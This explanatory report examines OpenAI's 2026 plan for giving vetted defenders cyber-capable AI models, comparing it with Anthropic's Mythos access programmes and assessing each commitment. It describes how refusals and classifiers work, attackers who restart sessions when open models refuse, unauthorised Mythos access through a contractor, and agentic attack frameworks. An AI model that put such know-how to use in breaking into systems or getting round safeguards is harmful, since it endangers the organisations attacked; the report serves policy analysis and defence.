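# OpenAI's "Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age" Roadmap: Its Commitments, Their Delivery and Their Reception

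## Cyber-capable AI and who could use it before the roadmap

In late April 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, a nine-page plan for giving vetted defenders, including federal, state and local governments, access to AI models with strong security skills. OpenAI calls it an Action Plan, but this report calls it "the roadmap". By then, AI models had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had each begun to decide who could use its strongest models.

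### How a model finds a flaw and helps fix it

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can abuse, and an exploit is a working method of abusing it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by the research group Epoch AI, treats finding vulnerabilities and building exploits as separate skills. An attacker needs both, because after finding a flaw they still have to work out the exact input that crashes the program or gives them control of it.

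A flaw in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on, illustrates the difference. When FFmpeg decodes a frame, it keeps a table recording which part of the picture each small block belongs to, and one number in that table means "nothing here yet". Ordinary video never has enough parts per frame for a real part to receive that number, but an attacker can build a file that does. FFmpeg then treats an empty position as a real neighbouring block, writes to memory it should not touch, and crashes. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 made it dangerous. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the vulnerability without human help. They also judged that it would be hard to turn into a working exploit, so its value to an attacker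 was modest.

Testers had long fuzzed FFmpeg, meaning they fed it millions of random files and watched for crashes. Their tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the fault. A language model works more like a human reviewer. Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses what might go wrong, runs the program to test the guess, and repeats. It then either reports that it found nothing or writes a bug report with steps to reproduce the fault.

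To cover a large project, the researchers first had the model rank each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a bug. Many copies of the model then worked on different files, starting with the likeliest, and a final copy read each report and discarded the trivial ones. The method is cheap but inconsistent. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The worst was a 27-year-old flaw that let a stranger crash the machine over a network.

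Repair follows a similar routine. *Introducing Aardvark*, published by OpenAI in October 2025, describes a security agent that first reads a whole codebase and writes a threat model, an account of what the software has to protect and how its design does so. The agent then checks each new code change against the threat model. When it suspects a flaw, it tries to trigger the flaw in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where a crash does no harm. If the flaw is real, OpenAI's coding agent Codex drafts a patch and a person reviews it. Aardvark found 92% of the known or deliberately planted flaws in test codebases.

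OpenAI renamed the product Codex Security in March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, the tool had scanned more than 1.2 million code changes over the preceding 30 days and flagged 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity problems.

Finding this many flaws creates work for maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after open-source software. They told OpenAI that they already had too many poor reports. Anthropic hired security contractors to check its model's reports by hand before passing them on, and the contractors' severity ratings exactly matched the model's in 89% of 198 cases. So the reports were mostly good, but checking them was slow. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that in early April maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Anthropic had found. A flaw remains open to anyone else who finds it until it is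 patched.

### Why the same skill serves attackers

Security people call such a skill dual-use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. Triggering a flaw, for example, lets a defender prove that it is real, but it is also a step towards an attacker's exploit. OpenAI's example is the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from a programmer preparing a fix or from somebody looking for a way in.

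A developer also cannot easily make a model better at defending software without making it better at attacking it. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to break into software. Carlini and colleagues attribute its ability to general gains in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised, and they found that the gains that improved its patching also improved its exploits. They tested its exploit writing on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned the flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model to find a way to take over a machine remotely overnight, and had a complete exploit the next morning.

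That last case matters most for access because it suggests that expertise no longer limits who can attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later explained that exploit-building worried Anthropic most, because the model could find weaknesses and chain them into a full attack.

These are a company's measurements of its own product, but separate tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) support the main claim. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports an improvement over earlier models, with the clearest gains on simulated attacks that take many steps. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, the institute's testers also found that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. This was the case in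 April 2026, and the models have improved since.

### Refusals, classifiers and identity checks

Companies limit these skills partly by training the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as one to steal passwords, while still answering a student's question about how such thefts work. The line between what a model will and will not do is called its refusal boundary.

A second safeguard, outside the model, is a classifier, an automated filter that sorts requests and answers into harmless and suspicious. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), when the classifier flags something, OpenAI may block the answer, send the request to a weaker model, or pass the case on for enforcement, which combines automated and human review. OpenAI also hires outside experts to try to get past all of these defences at once.

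Refusals and classifiers rely mainly on the content of a request, which in security work often reveals little about the requester's intent. Stricter settings block more attackers but also more programmers who want to fix flaws. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that no system could fully prevent misuse without badly hurting defenders. This trade-off explains the interest in also checking who is asking. A verified identity does not prove good intentions, but it lets a company relax refusals and classifiers for some users without relaxing them for everyone.

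OpenAI's models' scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which contestants break into practice systems, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. In a December post, the company said it would plan as though each new model might reach the "High" level defined in its internal safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can build working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or can meaningfully help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. OpenAI also promised a trusted access programme in that post.

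### Trusted Access for Cyber and Project Glasswing

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) pilot on February 5, 2026, alongside a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), people who verified their identity could do security work with fewer interruptions from the safeguards. Researchers and teams who needed a more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only level. The rules still barred everyone from stealing data, making or spreading malware, and testing systems without permission. OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits for defenders to spend on its models. It said it was moving early because other developers would soon offer models with similar skills, some of them open-weight models that anyone can download and run.

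Anthropic restricted access more tightly two months later. On April 7 it announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the terms of access. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to look for flaws in their own and shared software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write).

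Press reports usually put the number of organisations at about 40, which seems to leave out the named partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives roughly 50.

OpenAI responded within a week, releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber on April 14. The model is a "cyber-permissive" version of GPT-5.4, meaning that it was trained to refuse less. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it could also examine programs whose source code the user does not have, a routine task in studying malware. OpenAI announced that it was extending TAC to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios, in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, saw this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

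The large numbers described the intended size of TAC as a whole, and most of those people would get ordinary models with less friction. GPT-5.4-Cyber went only to the highest of several access levels, starting with a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI also warned of possible restrictions for customers whose use it could not see, such as those whose agreements bar it from keeping any of their data.

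On the day of the launch, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that anyone could try the basic check, which used a photograph of a government ID, but the best tools required a further application form. He felt this was not very different from Glasswing.

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published on April 16, listed 17 organisations that had signed up to support the company's efforts, most of them large banks and technology or security companies. Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks were already Glasswing partners. The two companies differed over how widely to release their strongest security models, but in mid-April those models were going to some of the same well-resourced firms. OpenAI had also given GPT-5.4-Cyber to the UK institute and its American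 counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for evaluation.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The two companies had very different standing with the US government. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, MeriTalk reports, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply chain risk, a designation that shuts a supplier out of defence work.

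The Pentagon issued two designations under two different laws, which is why the courts could reach opposite results. Anthropic (2026) explained the split in its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. A judge in California suspended one designation on March 26, and the government appealed. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the Washington court, which was hearing the challenge to the other designation, declined in early April to suspend it while the case went on. Only that designation was in force at the end of April.

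Both courts have since ruled more fully. In August the California judge found that the first designation was unlawful retaliation and saw no meaningful security threat in Anthropic's products (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 the Washington court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

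Anthropic asked the court on October 13 to rehear the case with all its judges. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to it, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

In practice, the label was never a complete ban. In April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was testing Mythos Preview. Other agencies moved away from Claude. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* notes that the State Department replaced it with an older OpenAI model in its internal AI system.

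### The federal demonstration of April 21

US government agencies did not have access to GPT-5.4-Cyber when OpenAI launched it. On April 14 OpenAI told reporters that talks were under way, and that it would carry out its own safety and governance reviews before it gave them access.

A week later, on April 21, OpenAI showed the model to about 50 people who work on cyber defence across the federal government. Most of them oversaw day-to-day security, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*. Agencies that wanted the model had to pass the same vetting as commercial customers. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued at the event that the company's approach would let more organisations, such as local water utilities, use advanced tools. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, hoped to work with departments to choose the most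 urgent uses and build channels for sharing threat intelligence. OpenAI was also working with state governments on access, and it began briefing allied governments that week.

Around April 23 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a more capable general model than the one on which it had built GPT-5.4-Cyber.

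## What the roadmap promises and how firmly

About a week after the federal demonstration, OpenAI published its plans for wider access in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026). The document opens with a letter from Sasha Baker, who had spoken at the demonstration. Baker writes that conversations with security experts in federal and state government and at major companies informed the plan, but does not name any of them. A page on the threat follows, then five pages of commitments grouped into five pillars, and a closing appeal to act quickly.

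OpenAI almost certainly published the roadmap on April 29, 2026. The document gives only the month, but the web page where OpenAI released it is dated April 29, and Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) appeared the same day. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* gives the publication date as April 30.

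OpenAI filed the roadmap under Global Affairs, but had filed its April posts about TAC under security and safety. The Global Affairs label fits because the document mixes promises about OpenAI's own conduct with proposals to governments. In *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, a CNN report based on an interview with Baker, Gold called it a "proposed" plan. Baker said OpenAI would return to Washington in the coming weeks for feedback on its tools and policy ideas, and would take some guidance from the White House. OpenAI still stood by the plan in October, when it presented *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* as building on it.

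### The five pillars

The access pillar would extend TAC to government defenders, companies whose work protects many others, small operators of critical infrastructure, and allied countries. OpenAI would vet and monitor users of stronger or more permissive models more strictly, an approach it calls "controlled acceleration". Many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities cannot run such models themselves, so OpenAI intends to reach them through intermediaries such as large security vendors, sector bodies, contractors that manage security for other organisations, and programmes supported by the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

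The next pillar, coordination, covers how AI companies, other firms and governments share what they know about attackers. The pillar on OpenAI's own security deals mainly with model theft, whether by taking a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) or by distillation (training a copy on the model's answers). The pillar on control after release covers safeguards, monitoring and the power to restrict or remove a user's access. The last pillar, on protecting ordinary users, relies largely on ChatGPT, which OpenAI says already receives more than 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam.

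### The commitments, one by one

To judge a plan like this, a reader has to turn its general language into questions with definite answers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, did this for eight commitments that AI companies made to the US government from 2023 onwards. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for company documents showing that each had been met. One broad sentence about managing the risks of AI, for instance, became four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. OpenAI scored 83%, the highest of 16 companies, against an average of 52%. The researchers advised that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company had reached it.

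The roadmap rarely does either. The last column of the table therefore gives a reasonable test for each commitment, since OpenAI supplied none. The firmness ratings combine the verb, who has to act, and whether there is a deadline:

- Strong: OpenAI can bring about a definite result itself and gives a time for it.
- Moderate: OpenAI says that it is acting or will act, but leaves the time or the result open.
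- Weak: OpenAI expresses a wish or a principle, or the task falls mainly to others.

| Commitment | Wording | Who must act | Deadline | Firmness | What would show it done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access: open TAC to government defenders at every level | "plans to" | OpenAI | "In the coming days" | Strong | Federal, state and local defenders using models through TAC |
| Access: put companies that protect many others first, starting with finance | "will prioritize" | OpenAI | "In the coming days" | Moderate | Admission figures by sector |
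| Access: reach small infrastructure operators | "intend to" | OpenAI and intermediaries | "In the coming days" | Moderate | Named intermediaries and the number of operators they serve |
| Access: extend TAC to allies | "intend to" | OpenAI and allied governments | "over time" | Moderate | Named countries whose defenders have access |
| Coordination: agree on the main threats | "want to" | OpenAI and governments | None | Weak | A joint threat assessment |
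| Coordination: share threat intelligence faster | "need" | Governments and industry | None | Weak | A working channel and shorter delays |
| Coordination: choose priority sectors and uses | "can help" | Governments | None | Weak | An official list of priorities |
| Coordination: join existing government channels | "want to" | OpenAI and agencies | None | Weak | OpenAI's participation in named channels |
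| Coordination: set up a real-time hub | "can take the lead" | Government | None | Weak | A hub in operation |
| Coordination: share more among AI labs | "want to" | OpenAI and its rivals | None | Weak | Faster or fuller sharing than before April |
| Own security: tighten defences, including against insiders | "are continuing", "are strengthening" | OpenAI | None | Moderate | An outside audit that compares defences over time |
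| Own security: have outsiders test those defences | "are also partnering" | OpenAI and testers | None | Moderate | Named testers and a summary of their findings |
| Own security: help secure open-source software | "are investing" | OpenAI | None | Moderate | Money spent, projects helped and flaws fixed |
| Control: keep improving the default safeguards | "will continue" | OpenAI | None | Moderate | Repeated public tests of refusals and classifiers |
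| Control: ask more of users as models get stronger | "should" | OpenAI and users | None | Weak | Published conditions for each access level |
| Control: watch for misuse with industry and large customers | "are partnering" | OpenAI, industry and customers | None | Moderate | Reports of misuse found this way |
| Control: restrict or remove access when risk rises | "must" | OpenAI | None | Moderate | Reported cases of OpenAI doing so |
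| Users: add security features to ChatGPT accounts | "will" | OpenAI | "In the coming days" | Strong | New features in users' accounts |
| Users: offer simpler security tools and guidance | "continued investments" | OpenAI | None | Moderate | New tools for households and small businesses |

OpenAI gave a time for only two promises, the wider TAC programme and the new account security, both due "in the coming days". The account promise is the easiest to check, because any user can look for the new settings, but OpenAI did not say what the features would be, so even a minor one would fulfil it. The TAC deadline introduces a list of four expansions, but the last, access for allies, is to happen "over time", which presumably overrides the deadline for that item.

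The coordination pillar has the weakest written commitments, which is understandable because OpenAI cannot commit a government or a rival to anything. TechInformed, a trade publication, described this part as a request for government to fill a gap that the company cannot close alone. But OpenAI could have been firmer about its own share of the work. It wants faster exchanges through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit backed by the leading AI labs, but it was already working with other labs there on a shared view of the threats in December 2025, so continuing that work would not be progress.

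The roadmap describes OpenAI's own security work almost entirely in the present tense. It says the company is raising its defences, strengthening checks on insiders and investing in open-source software. These promises to continue existing work are hard to break, especially without a baseline to measure against. OpenAI also says that outside organisations independently test its security, but its only example is an expanded partnership with Microsoft to protect OpenAI's infrastructure and disrupt attackers. That sounds more like joint defence than independent testing.

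A company may keep such promises without publishing evidence that it has. Wang and colleagues found the least public evidence on the protection of model weights. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies, though not OpenAI, scored zero. The researchers accepted that companies may have security reasons for keeping some of this information private, but thought they could disclose more without harm.

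### What the text leaves out

The roadmap gives no budget or numerical targets, does not list the eligible governments and does not commit OpenAI to reporting progress. Infosecurity Magazine noticed the missing list and inferred, from a reference to the United States and its allies, that American agencies might come first.

Two weeks before the roadmap, OpenAI had been more specific, giving a rough size for TAC and naming Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits as the first four recipients of its credits for defenders. Anthropic had likewise given sums of money and a reporting date for Project Glasswing. OpenAI later put a figure on its help for essential services, pledging $1 billion in September in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Daybreak is the cyber-defence programme it launched in May.

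Government plans often have the same gaps. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Cybersecurity* (2024) that the 2023 national cybersecurity strategy and its implementation plan lacked outcome measures and cost estimates. The White House cyber office replied that outcome measures were not yet realistic. The auditors disagreed, pointing out that the Treasury already tracked the number of ransomware incidents and their dollar value, about $886 million in 2021. The Trump administration's March 2026 strategy has only five pages of content, and *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that it raised considerable questions about how the administration would put its ambitions into practice.

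So the roadmap is not unusually vague for its kind. But the auditors' answer applies to OpenAI too. The company verifies TAC users, so it could presumably count how many work for governments, hospitals or water utilities. It could also report how many flaws those users fix, as it already did for its Codex Security tool. A progress report would have taken little work. Wang and colleagues suggest publishing one six months after a company makes its commitments, which would have been late October for the roadmap.

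Some coverage made the promises sound firmer than they were. OpenAI said it "plans to" expand access, but Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the company "vows" to expand TAC to governments, and Gold reported that it was already opening access to every vetted level.

### Testing the promise on government access

The promise to governments is one of the two firmest in the roadmap, but much of it is open to interpretation. In the roadmap, OpenAI says it plans to widen TAC in the coming days by "expanding access for government defenders at every level". It also says it is "creating pathways" for governments to use the models, along with technical support suited to their work.

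The timing is the simplest part. "Days" should not stretch to months, so two weeks, or until mid-May 2026, is a generous limit.

Federal agencies could already apply before the roadmap appeared, as Axios had reported, so letting them apply would not have expanded anything. Wang and colleagues similarly say that a report on voluntary commitments should help show whether a company did anything it would not have done anyway.

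"Government defenders" covers more than national security. OpenAI also mentions public health systems, emergency management and the delivery of benefits, so access for a few intelligence agencies would not be enough. "Every level" means federal, state and local, but the text sets no minimum for any of them, so on a literal reading, access for a single city could satisfy the local part.

The least clear word is "access", because TAC has several levels and the promise does not specify which of them governments would get. OpenAI does say that it wants trusted defenders to have the best available models, and Gold reported that approved government users would get special versions with fewer guardrails. Basic access alone would fall short of that. A "pathway" could also be just an application form, which is useful only if applicants are approved. The roadmap does not mention a price either, although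 Baker told Gold that cyber defence should not be only for the biggest companies that can afford it.

On a fair reading, full delivery would mean that by mid-May more than a token number of defenders at each of the three levels of government were using models through TAC. Those who qualified could get the cyber-permissive model, and OpenAI would be providing the promised support. Full delivery would not require every state or city to take part, because OpenAI cannot make them apply.

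Delivery would be partial if every level of government could apply but only federal agencies had gained access, if state and local defenders received only the ordinary models, or if the complete programme arrived months late. OpenAI would not have delivered if governments still had only what they had in April: demonstrations, briefings and the chance to apply on the same terms as a business.

Wang and colleagues counted only what companies themselves had published, so a zero in their scores can mean either that a company did nothing or that it did not document what it did. For government access, an agency's statement that its staff use the models is better evidence than OpenAI's announcement that a programme is open. Intelligence agencies may have good reasons to say nothing, so their silence proves little. Cities and state health departments have less reason for secrecy, and if none of them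 ever mentions using the models, that would count against OpenAI.

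## The case for wide access and how observers received it

The roadmap's opening letter, by Baker, argues against restricting models with strong security skills to a handful of chosen organisations. Companies that take this approach consider the models too risky to share widely, even for defence. She thinks this misses the central challenge, because attackers will not wait. Anthropic's Project Glasswing was the obvious example at the time, though the letter does not name the company.

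### The argument for controlled acceleration

OpenAI first predicts that AI models with strong security skills will not stay with a few leading American labs for long and will almost certainly become available worldwide, because techniques spread, competitors adapt and open-source alternatives improve. In its view, the United States and its allies therefore have a temporary lead, which they can either use to build better defences or let run out. OpenAI does not estimate how long the lead will last.

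The next premise is that attackers already benefit from AI. They use it to write phishing messages, scout targets, develop malware and avoid detection, and a mid-tier model is enough to give them a real advantage. They also have easy targets, such as old unsupported systems, unpatched machines and widely used open-source components with known flaws.

OpenAI argues that a country's security depends on government agencies, banks, cloud platforms, software makers, security companies, infrastructure operators, and state and local governments. If only a few of these defenders have a strong model, it says, the others are left exposed.

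OpenAI concludes that a wide range of vetted defenders should get strong models quickly, while the company keeps its safeguards, monitoring and power to intervene. It calls this policy controlled acceleration and presents it as a middle course between unrestricted release and access for a short list of selected organisations.

The conclusion also depends on two assumptions. The first is that defenders can use the models to fix flaws faster than attackers can use their own models to break into systems. If they can't, wide access mostly produces long lists of unfixed flaws. The second is that vetting and monitoring work well enough that adding users helps defenders more than attackers. OpenAI says it is confident that AI can shift the balance towards defence, and it describes the controls it would use, but it offers no evidence for either assumption.

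### Anthropic's case for a head start

Anthropic made the same prediction in April, writing that skills like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. But it wanted its launch partners to use the model to repair their systems before that happened. These partners run or maintain systems that make up a very large part of what attackers everywhere can target, so their repairs also protect many people who never use the model. General release would have to wait until safeguards could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. Anthropic planned to try those safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model.

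Anthropic did not present its restriction as permanent, saying in April that it eventually wanted users to be able to deploy models of this class safely and at scale. OpenAI's account of the alternative therefore matches Anthropic's practice that month better than its goal. The two companies disagreed mostly about whether stronger safeguards should come before wide access. Anthropic wanted to build them first, while OpenAI thought identity checks and monitoring already justified admitting many users, although it too began by giving its most permissive model to a limited group.

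On June 2 Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models as strong as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without protection against misuse. It also added about 150 organisations to its original 50 or so partners. The new partners were based in more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

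In the same post, Anthropic accepted much of what OpenAI had said about defenders. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. But it said that, as far as it knew, no developer had built safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone.

Anthropic responded on June 9 by releasing Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-class models for the general public that would not do dual-use security work. Within days, the Trump administration placed export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, citing security concerns, and at first barred foreign nationals from using them wherever they were. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 about two weeks later, after the administration relaxed the controls.

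Anthropic then widened access for defenders without giving most of them the model itself. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 21, 2026) argued that direct access is the greatest danger because a malicious user can keep steering the model towards harm. Someone who receives only a finished product, such as a patch or a security alert, has much less room to do so. Business customers could therefore have Mythos 5 scan code they owned and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes, which a person had to approve. Security suppliers would build the model into their own tools on the same principle, so a hospital using one might get a patch but could not ask the model to write an exploit.

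On October 6 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted security professionals models with fewer blocks. The programme now has three levels and covers the company's most capable models, and members of Project Glasswing are moving into one of them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists starting prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, just under a third of what the company had planned to charge Glasswing participants for Mythos Preview. Access to Mythos 5.2 is still limited to vetted organisations.

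By the autumn, Anthropic had a tiered scheme that looked much like TAC. It credits the change to improved classifiers and safeguards, which is consistent with the sequence it set out in April. OpenAI can fairly reply that Anthropic adopted wide, vetted access about six months after OpenAI began offering it. The companies still differ in emphasis. Anthropic delivers much of the benefit through finished outputs, whereas TAC mainly relaxes the limits on what a verified person may ask the model to do.

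### How fast attackers have gained these skills

The prediction that strong skills would spread has held up among the leading American labs. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy institute in Washington, compared models from spring 2026 and reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could find vulnerabilities similar to those Anthropic's Mythos had found and use them in attacks. Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was therefore very short.

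China's position is harder to judge. CSIS reports that most assessments put it either level already or slightly less than a year behind. A gap of almost a year may give defenders time for several rounds of repairs, but they have no head start if China is already level.

The best models have also improved since April. On December 1 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organisations on cyber defence, reported that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, which had no planted flaw for them to find. The NCSC called this a significant step up, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). So a rival that matches April's models is still behind the leaders. Each stronger model creates a new lead, and companies have to decide again who gets the model first, whereas OpenAI writes about a single lead that democracies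 will either use or lose.

Evidence that attackers benefit from weaker models is better now than in April, when OpenAI made the claim without describing a particular case. In a 2025 forecast, NCSC analysts expected most threat groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models, and thought capable open-source releases would probably make specialised tools easier to build.

For some time, attacks did not rise in step with the number of flaws AI was finding. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on September 22 that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable increase in attacks. The situation was much the same on November 3, when *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) covered the NCSC's annual report.

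Three weeks later, the NCSC blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) did report a marked rise since September in attacks carried out with AI. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a model plan and carry out the steps of an attack largely by itself. Developers wrote these tools for red teams, specialists whom organisations hire to attack their own systems. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the NCSC officials as saying that attackers combine the frameworks with cheap, capable open models or with access bought from illegal resellers.

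A typical attack tries, in quick succession, everything the target has connected to the internet. Some victims suffered outages, and others lost control of systems. The most prominent framework is Artex. It was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups are using it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Neither Johnson nor Martin gives a number for the overall rise in attacks.

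One of Johnson's examples shows how little skill an attacker now needs. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how to scout the network or which services to try. After 90 minutes the model had found and exploited a flaw that let it insert its own commands into a database. Loui said CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that hand more and more decisions to AI, and that even older open models such as China's DeepSeek were good enough for many of them. These models' safeguards are easy to get past, and if a model refuses, the attacker can start a new session.

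These cases fit OpenAI's claim about mid-tier models almost exactly. They also suggest that a company can't slow such attackers by keeping its strongest model from defenders, because the attackers aren't using that model. But they don't show that defenders need it. The NCSC officials stressed that none of the weaknesses were new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen. The attacks are also noisy, so a watchful defender can spot them, at least until somebody builds a quieter framework. An organisation can find and change an exposed password without a model that discovers unknown flaws in operating systems.

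### Whether access turns into repairs

Two months earlier, David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, who co-wrote the November post, had disputed the hopeful part of OpenAI's argument. Martin reports Chismon's view that AI will help attackers more than defenders, at least for now, even when both have it.

Chismon's reasoning starts from the point that attackers often get clearer feedback than defenders. An exploit either works or fails, so an attacker's software can check the result and try again thousands of times. Defensive work often has no such test. If nothing happens after a company changes its firewall, the change may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack.

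Mistakes are also worse for defenders than for attackers. An attacker usually loses very little when an exploit fails, but defenders work on live systems that their organisation depends on, and a bad patch can cut off remote access or stop a business function. For the people affected, that may be as bad as an attack. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it, which limits how much of the work a defender can hand to a model. Johnson mentions that American policymakers were recently looking into outages that seemed to come partly from the rush to patch flaws found by AI.

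Chismon recommends that defenders start by using AI for low-risk work, such as summarising threat intelligence for human analysts, and judge each further step partly by how far its effects would reach and how easily someone could reverse it. But he thinks organisations cannot yet rely on AI to act on its own in their defence. In September the NCSC was preparing to publish a research agenda on the problem.

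Other sources agree that repair is the slow part. In June Anthropic said the bottleneck was checking, disclosing and patching the flaws its model had found, more than 10,000 of them serious. CSIS notes that the best results from AI in defence still come mostly from controlled tests and pilot projects. It supports trusted access, but only alongside a quick way to decide which flaws matter most and an effective process for fixing them. It also wants Congress to fund help for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. An AI company can supply access and perhaps some of the repair tools, but not the engineers who test a patch at a water utility or the money to replace a twenty-year-old control system.

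None of this refutes OpenAI's case for wide access, since organisations that start learning to use the tools now should be better at it later. But it makes the expected benefit slower and less certain than the roadmap suggests. CSIS expects a period of severe vulnerability before new defences are in place everywhere. Johnson reports that Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, similarly compares the next few years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but also clears the undergrowth that makes such fires dangerous.

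### The Mythos leak and the length of the list

Wide access also assumes that vetting keeps out most of the wrong people, and an early test of that assumption came at Anthropic. Bloomberg reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private group on the chat service Discord had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a summary of Bloomberg's report, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with a guess about the model's online location, based on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies training data for AI.

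The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. It gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that the access had gone further, as The Next Web also reported.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, was not surprised. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that even a list of 40 or so companies probably meant that thousands of people could use the model, and that every addition made a leak more likely. He also said that China must already have the model, but he offered no evidence for this.

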